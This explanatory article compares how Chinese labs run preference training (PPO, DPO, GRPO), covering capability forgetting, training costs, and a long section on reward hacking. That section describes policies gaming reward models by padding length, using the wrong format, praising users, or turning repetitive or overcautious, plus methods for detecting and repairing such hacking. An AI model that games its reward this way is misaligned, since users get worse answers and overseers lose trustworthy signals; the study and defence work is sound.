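After preference training, ChatGLM did worse in some situations, a problem that Hou and colleagues call capability forgetting. In one of the two cases they describe, the SFT model had learned to call itself ChatGLM, but the preference-trained model answered "who are you?" by describing itself as an AI assistant. In the other, the model produced invalid JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. A person can still read JSON that is missing a closing bracket, but a program will reject it. Hou and colleagues point out that such failures matter in a commercial service, where other software may depend on the output.

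They suggest two causes. The prompts in preference training differ from those in supervised fine-tuning, so the model gets little practice in some abilities. The reward model also misses fine details. Most annotators probably consider "an AI assistant" as good an answer as "ChatGLM", and annotators who judge overall quality may not notice a missing bracket.

The KL penalty should discourage such changes, but it has limits. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty has a known form:

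π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

In other words, each answer's probability under the SFT model is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the SFT model outputs "ChatGLM" 90% of the time and "an AI assistant" 10% of the time, and the reward model scores "an AI assistant" higher by 0.3. With β at 0.1, the odds of "an AI assistant" increase by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability rises from 10% to 69%. A small error in the reward model can thus outweigh the penalty. A larger β would better preserve the name "ChatGLM" but would also limit improvements elsewhere.

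Zhipu's remedy was to keep practising the endangered skills. At each training step, the policy also trains by next-token prediction on a small number of prompts with human-written answers, chosen for particular tasks. The total loss is

L = L_reward − β · Σ log π(y | x),

where the sum covers the example answers and L_reward is the loss from reward maximisation. Hou and colleagues use the letter β here as well as for the KL penalty, but they do not say whether the two weights are equal. If the probability of the example answer "I am ChatGLM" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its contribution to the sum, before weighting, rises from 0.11 to 2.30, so the policy has a strong incentive to restore it. The KL penalty applies to whatever the policy happens to write, while this loss checks specific answers that the developers care about.

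OpenAI had already added next-token prediction on pretraining text to preference training for InstructGPT. Zhipu's version is more targeted, but it protects only the abilities developers think to include, and they may not learn that another ability has been lost until users complain. Hou and colleagues say the added loss term can reduce the problem, but they do not report how often the model gave the wrong name or invalid JSON before and after they added it.

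### Why Baichuan chose a different remedy

Baichuan's policy started from a merge of several SFT models. Lin and colleagues had found that versions of a model fine-tuned with different data or settings were good at different things, and that improving one area often made another worse. They therefore took the best model for each area and combined their parameters. Of the merging methods they tried, Model Stock gave the best overall result.

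Adding next-token loss on the fine-tuning examples during reinforcement learning turned the merged model back into something like an ordinary SFT model with reinforcement learning on top. This makes sense, because the loss trains the model to match the example answers, whereas the merged model may have learned different and better answers to the same prompts.

Lin and colleagues replaced the example answers with the merged model's own probabilities. They penalised the KL divergence, on the fine-tuning data, between the policy and the merged model it started from. The published formula adds this term to the quantity to be maximised, which would reward drift. This is presumably a misprint, as it contradicts the purpose they describe.

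They also changed how they calculated the divergence. A common shortcut uses only the probabilities of the token the policy generated. Suppose the merged model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The shortcut gives log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22, when the policy generates the first token, and 0.18 when it generates the second. The average over many tokens is correct, at 0.02, but individual values are noisy and can fall below zero, which is the divergence between identical models.

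Baichuan instead took the merged model's 500 most probable tokens at each position, rescaled each model's probabilities to sum to one over those tokens, and applied the full KL formula. The result is never negative. However, the calculation leaves out all other tokens, so it does not directly penalise the policy for giving more probability to a token outside the 500.

A KL term of this kind preserves the merged model's faults along with its strengths. If merging had already made a model lose its name, the KL term could not teach it again, whereas Zhipu's examples could. Lin and colleagues also saved the policy at regular intervals and tested it on a separate set for each type of task. If performance on one type began to fall, they changed its share of the training prompts. Such testing can reveal forgetting early enough to correct it, if the tests cover the affected ability.

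### PPO against DPO at Zhipu

DPO's loss for a stored pair is

−log σ( β · log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β · log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] ),

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. At the start, the policy equals the SFT model and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. It falls by exactly the same amount if training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making the good answer less likely.

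The original DPO method needs no reward model, but Hou and colleagues used theirs to select pairs of answers with different scores, so that they could make more pairs without more annotation. Because both methods drew on the same reward model, the comparison is a fairer test of the training methods, but it does not show how DPO would perform if trained directly on people's choices.

On AlignBench, the Chinese test that GPT-4 marks out of 10, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.37 after supervised fine-tuning, 6.68 after DPO and 6.75 after PPO. The 6-billion-parameter model scored 4.58, 4.80 and 4.90. PPO scored higher than DPO at both sizes, but the difference was much smaller than either method's gain over supervised fine-tuning. At the larger size, DPO scored higher in four of the eight categories (mathematics, writing, open questions and role-play) and PPO in three, with one tie. Hou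 and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a difference of 0.07 could be due to chance.

The scores may understate PPO's advantage, because DPO's answers were longer and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. The human evaluation can't confirm this, since it compared only the PPO and SFT models.

Hou and colleagues also discuss fine-tuning a model on the best of several sampled answers. This method uses only good answers, whereas DPO also learns from bad ones. They expect PPO to do better than either, because it learns from answers the latest policy has written. With DPO, the stored answers become less typical of the policy as it changes.

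### GRPO against PPO at Baichuan

Lin and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO on three instruction-following tests. GRPO scored 3.7% higher on FollowBench and 1.0% higher on CFBench, but 0.5% lower on SysBench. They conclude that the two methods are comparable, which is reasonable because the differences are small and don't all favour the same method. Baichuan's own researchers contributed to CFBench and SysBench, and none of the three tests measures writing or mathematics. Lin and colleagues also report that GRPO beat DPO and a related method, KTO, but they give no scores for this.

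GRPO was chosen over PPO because it saved nearly half of the training resources. PPO uses four models: the policy, the SFT model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value model. GRPO removes the value model, which is often as large as the policy and which PPO has to train alongside it.

Like Zhipu's stored answer, the average reward in a GRPO group is a baseline for judging a new answer to the same prompt. Unlike the fixed stored answer, the average changes as the policy does. If every new poem is better than the stored one, all of them have positive differences, but GRPO still favours only those above the group average. Baichuan used just three answers per prompt, which makes the average noisy, while Zhipu used 32 for GLM-5's reasoning training.

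Stored answers remain useful alongside GRPO. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a generative reward model that compares each answer in a group with an anchor answer and outputs a verdict. The developers found that this worked better than scoring each answer separately, which compressed the scores in a group into about a quarter of the available range. This fits Hou and colleagues' view that reward models are better at comparing answers than at scoring them individually.

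GRPO also makes Zhipu's variance filter more important. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the average, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. When rewards differ only slightly, the effect depends on the version of GRPO. The original version, which Zhipu used for GLM-5, divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 then push the policy as hard as rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, even if the small differences are only noise in the reward model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version that subtracts the average without dividing, so small differences in reward push the policy only slightly.

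Later teams have measured the benefit of avoiding uniform groups, though only on problems with checkable answers. One method, dynamic sampling, replaces prompts during training if their answers are all right or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025) reports that this raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. The researchers had already added four other improvements, so dynamic sampling alone might produce a different gain.

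Zhipu adjusted the difficulty of the problems instead. According to *GLM-4.5*, a small experimental model stopped improving when it trained only on moderately difficult problems. It kept improving when the developers switched to problems it had failed in all 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. A small group of sampled answers to such a problem would usually all be wrong, so the method requires many samples or a policy that has improved since the developers chose the problems.

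### What the training costs

Hou and colleagues needed 8 or 16 servers for PPO. Running them for two to three days takes about 3,100 to 9,200 A100 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the rental price that *DeepSeek-V3.2* assumes for the newer H800, one run would cost roughly $6,000 to $18,000. Developers rarely get everything right in one run, so the total cost is likely to be several times higher.

Generating answers takes more than 80% of the training time. A model writes one token at a time, so a 400-token answer requires 400 passes through the network, one after another. The update that follows can process all of the answer's tokens at once. If generation takes 80% of the time, doubling its speed shortens a run by 40%, while doubling the speed of everything else shortens it by only 10%.

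Generating text during training also affects how developers divide the work between processors. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, Zhipu places different layers of the model on different processors and passes data from one to the next. During generation, most of those processors would sit idle while a token passed through the others. For PPO, the team therefore split the calculations within each layer and ran copies of the model on different prompts. DPO generates nothing during training, so it can use the same arrangement as supervised fine-tuning.

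Baichuan's saving of nearly half may refer mainly to memory and the number of processors rather than training time. GRPO drops the value model, but this does not speed up generation. If generation took 80% of the time at Baichuan, as it did at Zhipu, GRPO could shorten training by at most a fifth.

Lin and colleagues also saved memory by storing fewer intermediate results during training. Training normally requires keeping each layer's results until the update is calculated, but developers often keep only those at certain checkpoints and recalculate the rest when needed. Baichuan placed checkpoints several layers apart instead of at every layer. For L layers with n intermediate results each and a checkpoint every k layers, the memory required is proportional to kn + L/k, which is lowest when k = √(L/n). With 80 layers and 5 results per layer, a checkpoint every 4 layers is best and takes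 40 units of memory, compared with 85 for a checkpoint at every layer. For a model of more than 70 billion parameters and texts of 16,000 tokens, the wider spacing cut the minimum number of processors from 128 to 40.

Longer answers and tasks have since made generation an even bigger concern. When a model works on a long task with tools, processors may sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes. For such tasks, *GLM-5* describes a system that runs generation and training separately, so neither has to wait for the other. But the policy may have changed by the time it learns from an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers had a similar problem because they generated answers in large batches and used them for several updates. They ignored answers with below-average rewards if the policy had changed too much since generating them, reasoning that such outdated mistakes can mislead it.

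*DeepSeek-V4* points out that if a system restarts every unfinished answer after an interruption, the model learns to write shorter answers, because short ones are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek's system instead saves each token as the model writes it and resumes from the last one saved.

### How teams train on preferences in 2025 and 2026

GRPO has become the usual choice. *ABC-Align* (2026) calls it a standard recipe for reasoning models, and Zhipu, which used PPO for ChatGLM, adopted it for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. DPO is now used less, partly because much of the training uses checkable rewards. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPO needs pairs of answers and does not naturally handle a numerical reward such as a test result.

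Preference training has also moved later in the process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on reasoning, then more supervised fine-tuning, then a second round of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and harmless. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that R1's developers could safely add preference rewards only once the model's reasoning was well established. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar order at Alibaba, where general reinforcement learning is the last of four stages. Alibaba tests the model's abilities after each of the last three.

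Each additional training stage can make a model lose earlier abilities. Zhipu's developers saw this when they tried raising the limit on answer length in steps during reasoning training. Their small experimental model could already write 64,000-token answers after supervised fine-tuning, but a stage with a shorter limit made it lose that ability, and later training at the full length did not fully restore it. They therefore used the full length from the start.

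Some developers have weakened or removed the KL penalty. Zhipu left it out of GLM-4.5's reasoning training, and DeepSeek varied its strength by subject for V3.2, finding that a weak penalty or none at all could work better for mathematics. A program that checks answers makes fewer mistakes than a reward model, so there is less reason to restrict how far the policy moves. But the penalty also helps to preserve unrelated abilities. In *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), a small Qwen model was trained with GRPO on preference rewards without a penalty, and its KL divergence rose steadily from about 0.25 to 0.74 over 400 iterations. The researchers were promoting a rival method, and a rising divergence alone does not prove that a model has lost an ability.

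Teams now use several other methods to prevent or repair losses. For GLM-4.5, Zhipu added a separate round of training, with its own set of prompts, to target faults such as language mixing, repetition and bad formatting. These faults often appear in fewer than 1% of answers. At a rate of 1%, a group of eight answers has only an 8% chance of containing the fault, so ordinary training rarely penalises it. The method is more systematic than Zhipu's earlier work on ChatGLM's name and JSON output, and it uses penalties instead of examples.

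DeepSeek tried to avoid forgetting in V3.2 by training on reasoning, tool use and human preferences in one stage, so the model kept practising each ability while it learned the others. For V4, it replaced this stage with on-policy distillation. It first used GRPO to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. The final model then generated its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each possible next token towards those of more than ten specialists.

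Zhipu uses the same idea in GLM-5 as a final repair. Reasoning, tool use and general preferences each have their own stage, and the finished models from earlier stages then act as teachers. For each token that the policy writes, the training signal is

log [ π_teacher / π ].

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the policy gives it 0.3, the signal is 0.69 and the token becomes more likely. With 0.1 from the teacher and 0.4 from the policy, the signal is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. Training needs only one answer per prompt from the policy, because it no longer compares several.

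This is close to Baichuan's solution, since in both cases the model matches another model's probabilities rather than a written example. DeepSeek goes further than Baichuan by matching probabilities across the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because estimates from single tokens made training unstable. Distillation can also recover abilities that the current policy has lost, as long as an earlier model still has them and the prompts require them. It will also pass on the teachers' faults, including any tricks they have learned for earning reward.

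*DeepSeek-V4* claims that distillation largely avoids the losses that often come with merging parameters, as Baichuan did, or with combined training, which DeepSeek used for V3.2. Its description of the method gives no figures for those losses. DeepSeek's switch to distillation suggests that combined training had not solved the problem to its satisfaction.

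## Reward hacking: symptoms and remedies

A slight but consistent bias in a reward model can lead to substantial reward hacking. Suppose a reward model adds 0.001 to the score for every token, and the SFT model's answers to a prompt average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100. If the lengths are normally distributed and nothing else affects the reward, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, with a KL coefficient β of 0.1, writes answers that average 400 tokens.

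### Answers that grow longer

People tend to prefer long, well-structured answers, so a reward model can learn to score length and structure and overlook the content. Hou and colleagues at Zhipu expected trouble with length before they trained ChatGLM's reward model, so they adjusted the preference data using bucket-based length balancing. They grouped answer pairs with similar differences in length into buckets, then balanced each bucket so that the better answer was longer as often as it was shorter.

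The table applies this to 1,600 invented pairs.

| Difference in length | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Pairs left after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 tokens | 300 | 500 | 300 + 300 |
| 51–200 tokens | 300 | 250 | 250 + 250 |
| More than 200 tokens | 200 | 50 | 50 + 50 |
| Total | 800 | 800 | 1,200 |

Before any correction, the longer answer wins exactly half of these pairs overall, but it wins 80% of those in which it is more than 200 tokens longer. A reward model could learn from this that very long answers are good. Balancing within buckets removes the pattern but discards 400 pairs.

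Some bias can remain within a bucket. In the middle row, the better answer might typically be 180 tokens longer than the other in some pairs but only 70 tokens shorter in the rest. Hou and colleagues note that narrower buckets work better for this reason. However, narrow buckets also hold fewer pairs, and a bucket in which the longer answer is always the better one would lose all of them. Hou and colleagues do not give the width of their buckets or say whether they equalised the numbers by dropping pairs or repeating some.

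After preference training, most of the ChatGLM models still wrote longer answers. The table shows the average length in tokens.

| Model | 6 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 255.3 | 305.6 |
| DPO | 427.5 | 410.9 |
| PPO | 237.4 | 379.6 |

Hou and colleagues report that answers from the larger model grew by 32.6% with DPO and 22.9% with PPO, but their averages give increases of 34.5% and 24.2%. They also write that all the trained models gave longer answers than the SFT model, yet the small PPO model's answers were 7% shorter. Either that statement or the figure of 237.4 is wrong.

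The discrepancy matters because Hou and colleagues suggest that longer answers may explain part of the improvement in creative writing, which GPT-4 judged. If 237.4 is correct, length probably doesn't explain the small PPO model's improvement, because its AlignBench writing score rose from 6.72 to 7.13 while its answers became shorter. The small DPO model's answers were 67% longer than the SFT model's, but it scored only 6.85. At 32 billion parameters, length could have influenced the human evaluation as well as GPT-4's, since Xiaohongshu found that its annotators also tended to favour moderately longer answers.

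Hou and colleagues did not train a reward model without length balancing, so the growth in length does not show whether balancing worked. Answers might have grown even longer without it.

### Tests of length balancing

Elsewhere, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested nearly the same method in *A Long Way to Go*, balancing three English datasets using buckets 10 tokens wide. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD has conversations with machine-generated preferences. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama reward models on each dataset with and without balancing, then measured the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt.

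| Dataset | Accuracy, unbalanced | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation with length, unbalanced | Correlation with length, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing removed nearly all the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but hardly changed it on RLCD. The researchers suspect that reward models rely too much on a small number of easy pairs. On most training pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close throughout training. Where the reward model separated them clearly, it mostly favoured the longer answer, including in many cases where that answer was worse.

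The drop in accuracy overstates what the reward models lost. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, point out that the preferred answer was longer in 58% of their test pairs, so always choosing the answer with more tokens would score 58%. On the WebGPT pairs, the same rule would score 55.7%, less than 6 points below the unbalanced reward model. Zhao and colleagues therefore report accuracy separately for pairs in which the better answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. A reward model that relies on length will do well on the first group and badly on the second.

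They also found that reward rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones, and sometimes fell slightly for the longest. Because this length bias is nonlinear, the common remedy of subtracting a fixed amount per token would correct too little at one end of the range or too much at the other.

A better-balanced reward model does not always produce a better policy. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257, and a panel of OpenAI models preferred it to the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 to 82 tokens, but the panel preferred the policy trained with the balanced model only 44% of the time.

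To see how much of PPO's success depended on length, Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with a reward that ignored content:

R = 1 − | length / L − 1 |,

where L is a target length. With L at 156, as for WebGPT, an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5 and one of 156 tokens earns 1. The panel preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

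Padding alone does not explain this result. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length averaged only 118 tokens, compared with 100 for the SFT model and 230 for ordinary PPO. The longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to write more descriptive text to reach the target length. The panel may also have favoured longer answers. These policies were also much smaller than the larger ChatGLM model.

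Changing policy training instead of the reward model had drawbacks too. Tripling the KL penalty cut WebGPT answers from 230 to 120 tokens, but the panel preferred the result to ordinary PPO only 45% of the time. A direct penalty on length stopped the reward from improving on two of the three datasets.

### When a longer answer is better

Balancing treats every preference for length as a fault, but people often have good reason to want a longer answer. Someone planning three days in Beijing needs more text than someone asking for the city's population. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, at the Chinese financial-technology company Du Xiaoman, therefore let the effect of length depend on the prompt. Their reward model calculates

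score = quality + w · length score,

where w is a weight that it predicts from the prompt alone. During training, extra loss terms make the length score follow the number of tokens and keep the quality score unrelated to it.

Suppose a long answer has a quality of 1.0 and a length score of 2, and a short one has a quality of 1.3 and a length score of 1. With w at 0.1, suitable for a simple factual question, the short answer scores higher, at 1.4 to the long one's 1.2. With w at 0.8, suitable for an itinerary, the long answer scores higher, at 2.6 to 2.1.

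On WebGPT, Bu and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary reward model, length balancing, and ODIN, which also separates length from quality but discards the length score. They then trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Policy's average length | Wins and losses against ordinary |
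|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 | – |
| Length-balanced | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 | 28% and 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 | 37% and 28% |

The SFT model's answers averaged 198 tokens, so the policy trained with length balancing overcorrected and lost to the ordinary policy. The adaptive policy lengthened answers by 15%, about half as much as the ordinary policy, and was the only corrected policy to win more often than it lost.

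The gain in accuracy did not hold in most other settings. The adaptive reward model beat length balancing and ODIN on two other datasets and with two other starting models, but it beat the ordinary reward model in only one of those four tests. On Stack, it scored 59.1%, while the ordinary reward model scored 60.7%.

The evidence that the method adapts to different kinds of prompt is also weaker than it seems, because the researchers call a pair "length-sensitive" if the preferred answer is longer and "length-neutral" otherwise. These labels describe which answer was preferred, not what the user needed. A more direct test used questions from several Reddit forums, and the adaptive reward model's scores depended more on length in forums where people's votes did too. All these tests used English data. Bu and colleagues also found that length hacking did not appear with every model and dataset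 they tried, so a correction that helps one developer may harm another's model.

### The wrong format

Skywork AI noticed a different problem when it applied RLHF to its products. Models tended to answer in one particular format, whatever the user had requested. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues trace this to the Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't set a zero point for scores, so a reward model can add any constant to the scores for a prompt. If all the answers to that prompt are in the same format, the reward model may associate the constant with the format as well as the prompt.

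If the preference data pair technical articles only with each other, and advertisements only with each other, the reward model may score articles around 5 and advertisements around 2 without any increase in the loss. During policy training, the policy may then write an article when asked for an advertisement. The reward model has never compared the two formats for the same request, so it may score the article higher than an advertisement, as it has always done.

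In one of Skywork's examples, the user asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and the ordinary reward model scored a technical article (−3.01) above an advertisement (−3.15). When the user asked for a journal entry about a starry sky, the same model ranked the technical article last of five formats, but it still ranked a poem above a dated record of the evening.

Skywork's remedy, prompt bias calibration, adds a term to the reward model's loss:

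(r_w − C)² + (r_l − C)².

C is the average score of the answers to a prompt, estimated from the prompt alone. This term pulls the two scores towards the prompt's average, whereas Zhipu pulls them towards zero and Baichuan pulls them towards human ratings. During policy training, the developers subtract C from the reward.

Subtracting C, like subtracting Zhipu's reference baseline, does not change which answer to a prompt scores highest, so any correction must come from the extra loss term's effect on the reward model during training. The method does seem to help in Skywork's examples, where the calibrated reward model ranked the advertisement and the dated record first for their respective prompts. Average scores for different formats also moved closer together on a dataset of 50,000 prompt-response pairs in 20 formats that the team had built for the purpose.

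The effect on the trained policy is less clear. With calibration alone, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved on a reading test from 29.5 to 31.6, but its score on MT-bench conversations fell from 3.09 to 2.98. The calibrated reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat also fell, from 90% to 74%. Correcting for length and format together raised the MT-bench score to 3.67. None of these tests measures how often the policy writes in the requested format, which was the original complaint. The researchers acknowledge that their constraints can reduce the reward model's accuracy and that they cannot guarantee a correct ranking when formats differ.

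Having annotators compare an advertisement with an article written for the same request might address the cause more directly, because the Bradley-Terry loss would then penalise the reward model for preferring the article.

### Collapse during training

Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance warn that a reward model trained on poor data can even lead PPO towards unintelligible text, and that small differences in PPO's settings can make a run fail. They found that the policy's perplexity, the length of its answers, and its KL divergence from the SFT model were better indicators of whether a run was stable than the reward and the training loss. This makes sense because a policy that exploits the reward model earns a high reward by definition.

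Perplexity measures how many tokens the policy is, in effect, choosing between at each step. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

exp[ −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n ].

A sharp fall in perplexity can mean that the policy is repeating itself, and a sharp rise can mean that its text is becoming incoherent. For example, perplexity is 4 if the policy gives every token in its answer a probability of 0.25, but only about 1.1 if it has settled on a stock phrase and gives every token a probability of 0.9.

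The KL divergence is a sum over tokens, so it grows with the length of the answer as well as with changes in wording. At 0.01 per token, it is 3 for a 300-token answer and 4 for a 400-token answer, even though the policy's choice of words is no more unusual. Dividing by length separates the two effects.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that constraints on the policy matter most for preventing collapse. They say the KL penalty helps by stopping the policy from settling too early on one kind of answer and by keeping answers similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are more reliable. They combined several such measures in a version of PPO called PPO-max and report that it allowed longer training on more data, with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

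### Patching the reward model

According to *InternLM2 Technical Report*, Shanghai AI Laboratory ran three rounds of PPO and repaired its reward model after each one, using a fast path and a slow path.

The fast path deals with exploits that developers can spot. As PPO continues, the policy moves towards answers with very high rewards, where faults in the reward model become easier to see. After each round, the developers looked for exploits and built preference pairs from answers that the policy had written early and late in the round. For example, if the policy had started to end every answer with a paragraph of praise for the user, a pair would mark an early answer without the praise as better than a late one with it. *InternLM2 Technical Report* reports that 20 to 100 such pairs are enough to largely prevent the reward model from giving high rewards to a particular exploit again.

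That is a tiny number compared with the reward model's 2.4 million training pairs, but it could be enough, perhaps because the laboratory's loss function gives easy pairs less weight. Almost by definition, the reward model gets a pair wrong if the pair exposes an exploit. If the model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.1, the pair adds 2.30 to the loss, while an easy pair with a probability of 0.95 adds about 0.0005.

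The slow path improves the reward model's judgement of strong answers in general. Professional annotators compare answers from the SFT model, the early policy and the late policy. This resembles Anthropic's earlier practice of updating its reward model and policy about once a week with new human feedback. But labelling takes time, so the laboratory began each round with the judgements it had already collected. The reward model might therefore lack human judgements of the newest policy's answers, which are the most likely to contain new exploits.

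The developers credit this work with part of the stability of their PPO training. They do not list the exploits they found or compare policies trained with and without the repairs. Repairs cover only the faults that someone has noticed, and a policy that can no longer earn reward from praise may find another exploit. Repeating the process for three rounds gives the developers a chance to fix new exploits, but *InternLM2 Technical Report* doesn't say whether exploits became rarer.

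### Too much training on preferences

Reward hacking often appears only after training has improved a model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe how people usually like a model's answers better as the reward rises, until the policy begins to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The answers then get worse even as the reward keeps rising, and may become repetitive or overcautious, for example.

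One remedy is to stop using a preference reward before the model starts to exploit it. DeepSeek's developers found that too many training steps with such a reward may lead to reward hacking, so they used one only briefly for DeepSeek-R1. In the second round of reinforcement learning, the model first trained for 1,300 steps on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards. The developers added general requests and preference rewards only for the last 400 steps.

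The time limit was especially important because the KL penalty was weak. In the first round, β was 0.001, so an answer that had become four times as likely lost only about 0.0014 in reward. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not count any earlier drift. They kept most of these settings for the second round.

Limiting the number of training steps gives the policy less time to exploit the reward model's errors, but also less time to learn from its accurate scores, and the errors themselves remain. Shanghai AI Laboratory instead trained for about 400 iterations and released the version that did best on its validation sets. This method can catch a decline if the validation sets measure what the reward model gets wrong.

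The preferences behind DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward came from DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair of answers four times, in random order. The developers averaged its judgements and kept 66,000 pairs in which the scores differed by more than 1. This reward may therefore reflect DeepSeek-V3's preferences as well as users'. For safety, the developers used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines, but *DeepSeek-R1* does not state whether people or models applied the labels.

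The developers also had the helpfulness reward model score only the final answer, so the policy could not raise its reward by making its reasoning look impressive. The safety model read the reasoning as well, because harmful content can appear there.

To reduce length bias, they made the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset overall. If this means only that the average lengths match, it is a weaker safeguard than Zhipu's buckets. Suppose the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer in nine of ten pairs and 180 tokens shorter in the other. The averages are equal, but the longer answer is still preferred 90% of the time.

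### Monitoring without a measure of quality

Teams cannot have people judge every answer during training, so they have to rely on indirect signs of hacking. One sign is that average reward rises overall but not among answers of similar length. Suppose short answers earn an average reward of 1 and long ones 2, both before and after training. If the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%, the overall average rises from 1.2 to 1.8, although neither group has improved.

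Singhal and colleagues measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from longer answers. They sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and calculated the gain within each group. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average reward by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that, about 2%, came from gains within groups. The within-group share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. A developer could make the same calculation for answers with and without headings or bullet points, but the method works only for features that someone has thought to examine.

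Miao and colleagues, who come from several universities and ByteDance's TikTok, propose a measure that does not depend on naming the fault in advance. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training encourages this list to retain whatever helps to predict people's preferences and to drop everything else. The researchers then calculate how far each of the policy's answers lies from those of the SFT model:

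D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where h is the list for one answer, μ is the average list for the SFT model's answers, and Σ describes how those lists vary. With only one number in the list, D is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the SFT model's lists follow a bell curve, the researchers can calculate how often an ordinary answer would lie that far out. They flag an answer when the probability is below a threshold such as 1%, and use the share of flagged answers as a measure of how serious the hacking is.

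A 1% threshold would flag about 10 of every 1,000 ordinary answers by chance. If the number of flagged answers per 1,000 rose to 200 during training, a developer could stop the run or return to an earlier version of the policy. Miao and colleagues report that hacked answers stood out in this way across four language models and 15 datasets, while normal answers from trained policies stayed close to those of the SFT model.

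The researchers relied on GPT-4 to identify the hacked answers, so the measure may miss faults that GPT-4 misses. If annotators favour long answers, length helps to predict their preferences, so the compressed list may retain information about length. The policy could then gradually lengthen its answers without many of them looking unusual.

Tests with checkable answers can reveal a loss of ability in mathematics or code, but to detect a decline in writing or advice, people still have to compare answers from different stages of training, preferably of similar length. With 400 comparisons and no ties, the margin of error on a win rate is about 5 percentage points. At the pace Xiaohongshu reported for its three-way comparisons, one annotator would need ten working days to make that many, while a PPO run for the larger ChatGLM model took two to three days. A team can therefore track length,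 perplexity and KL divergence at every step, but it has time for human comparisons of only a few versions of the policy.

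## Combining rules, human preferences and model judges in one reward

Monitoring can reveal reward hacking once it has begun. Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance have also tried to make the reward harder to exploit by no longer relying on a single preference score. They check answers with a program where they can and use reward models and LLM judges for the rest.

A preference score is least reliable when one small error ruins an answer. A solution with a wrong digit in its third line reads as well as a correct one, and annotators who judge overall quality may miss the mistake. Hou and colleagues saw this with errors in code, and even the largest WorldPM reward models misordered many pairs of mathematics answers. A program that compares the final result with a known answer rarely makes such mistakes and is unaffected by fluent writing. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the developers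 used rules wherever possible because rules are hard to manipulate.

### Rewards for three kinds of prompt

One user might ask for the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours, another for a summary of an article in exactly three bullet points, and a third for an 800-character Chinese essay about a childhood kitchen.

For problems with a definite answer, such as a train's speed, DeepSeek required the model to put its answer in a set format, for example in a box, so that a program could find and check it. A typical reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the correct answer is given as "72 km/h", a strict rule would reject "20 metres per second", although it is the same speed. *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a more flexible method, in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores the model's answer against a reference answer.

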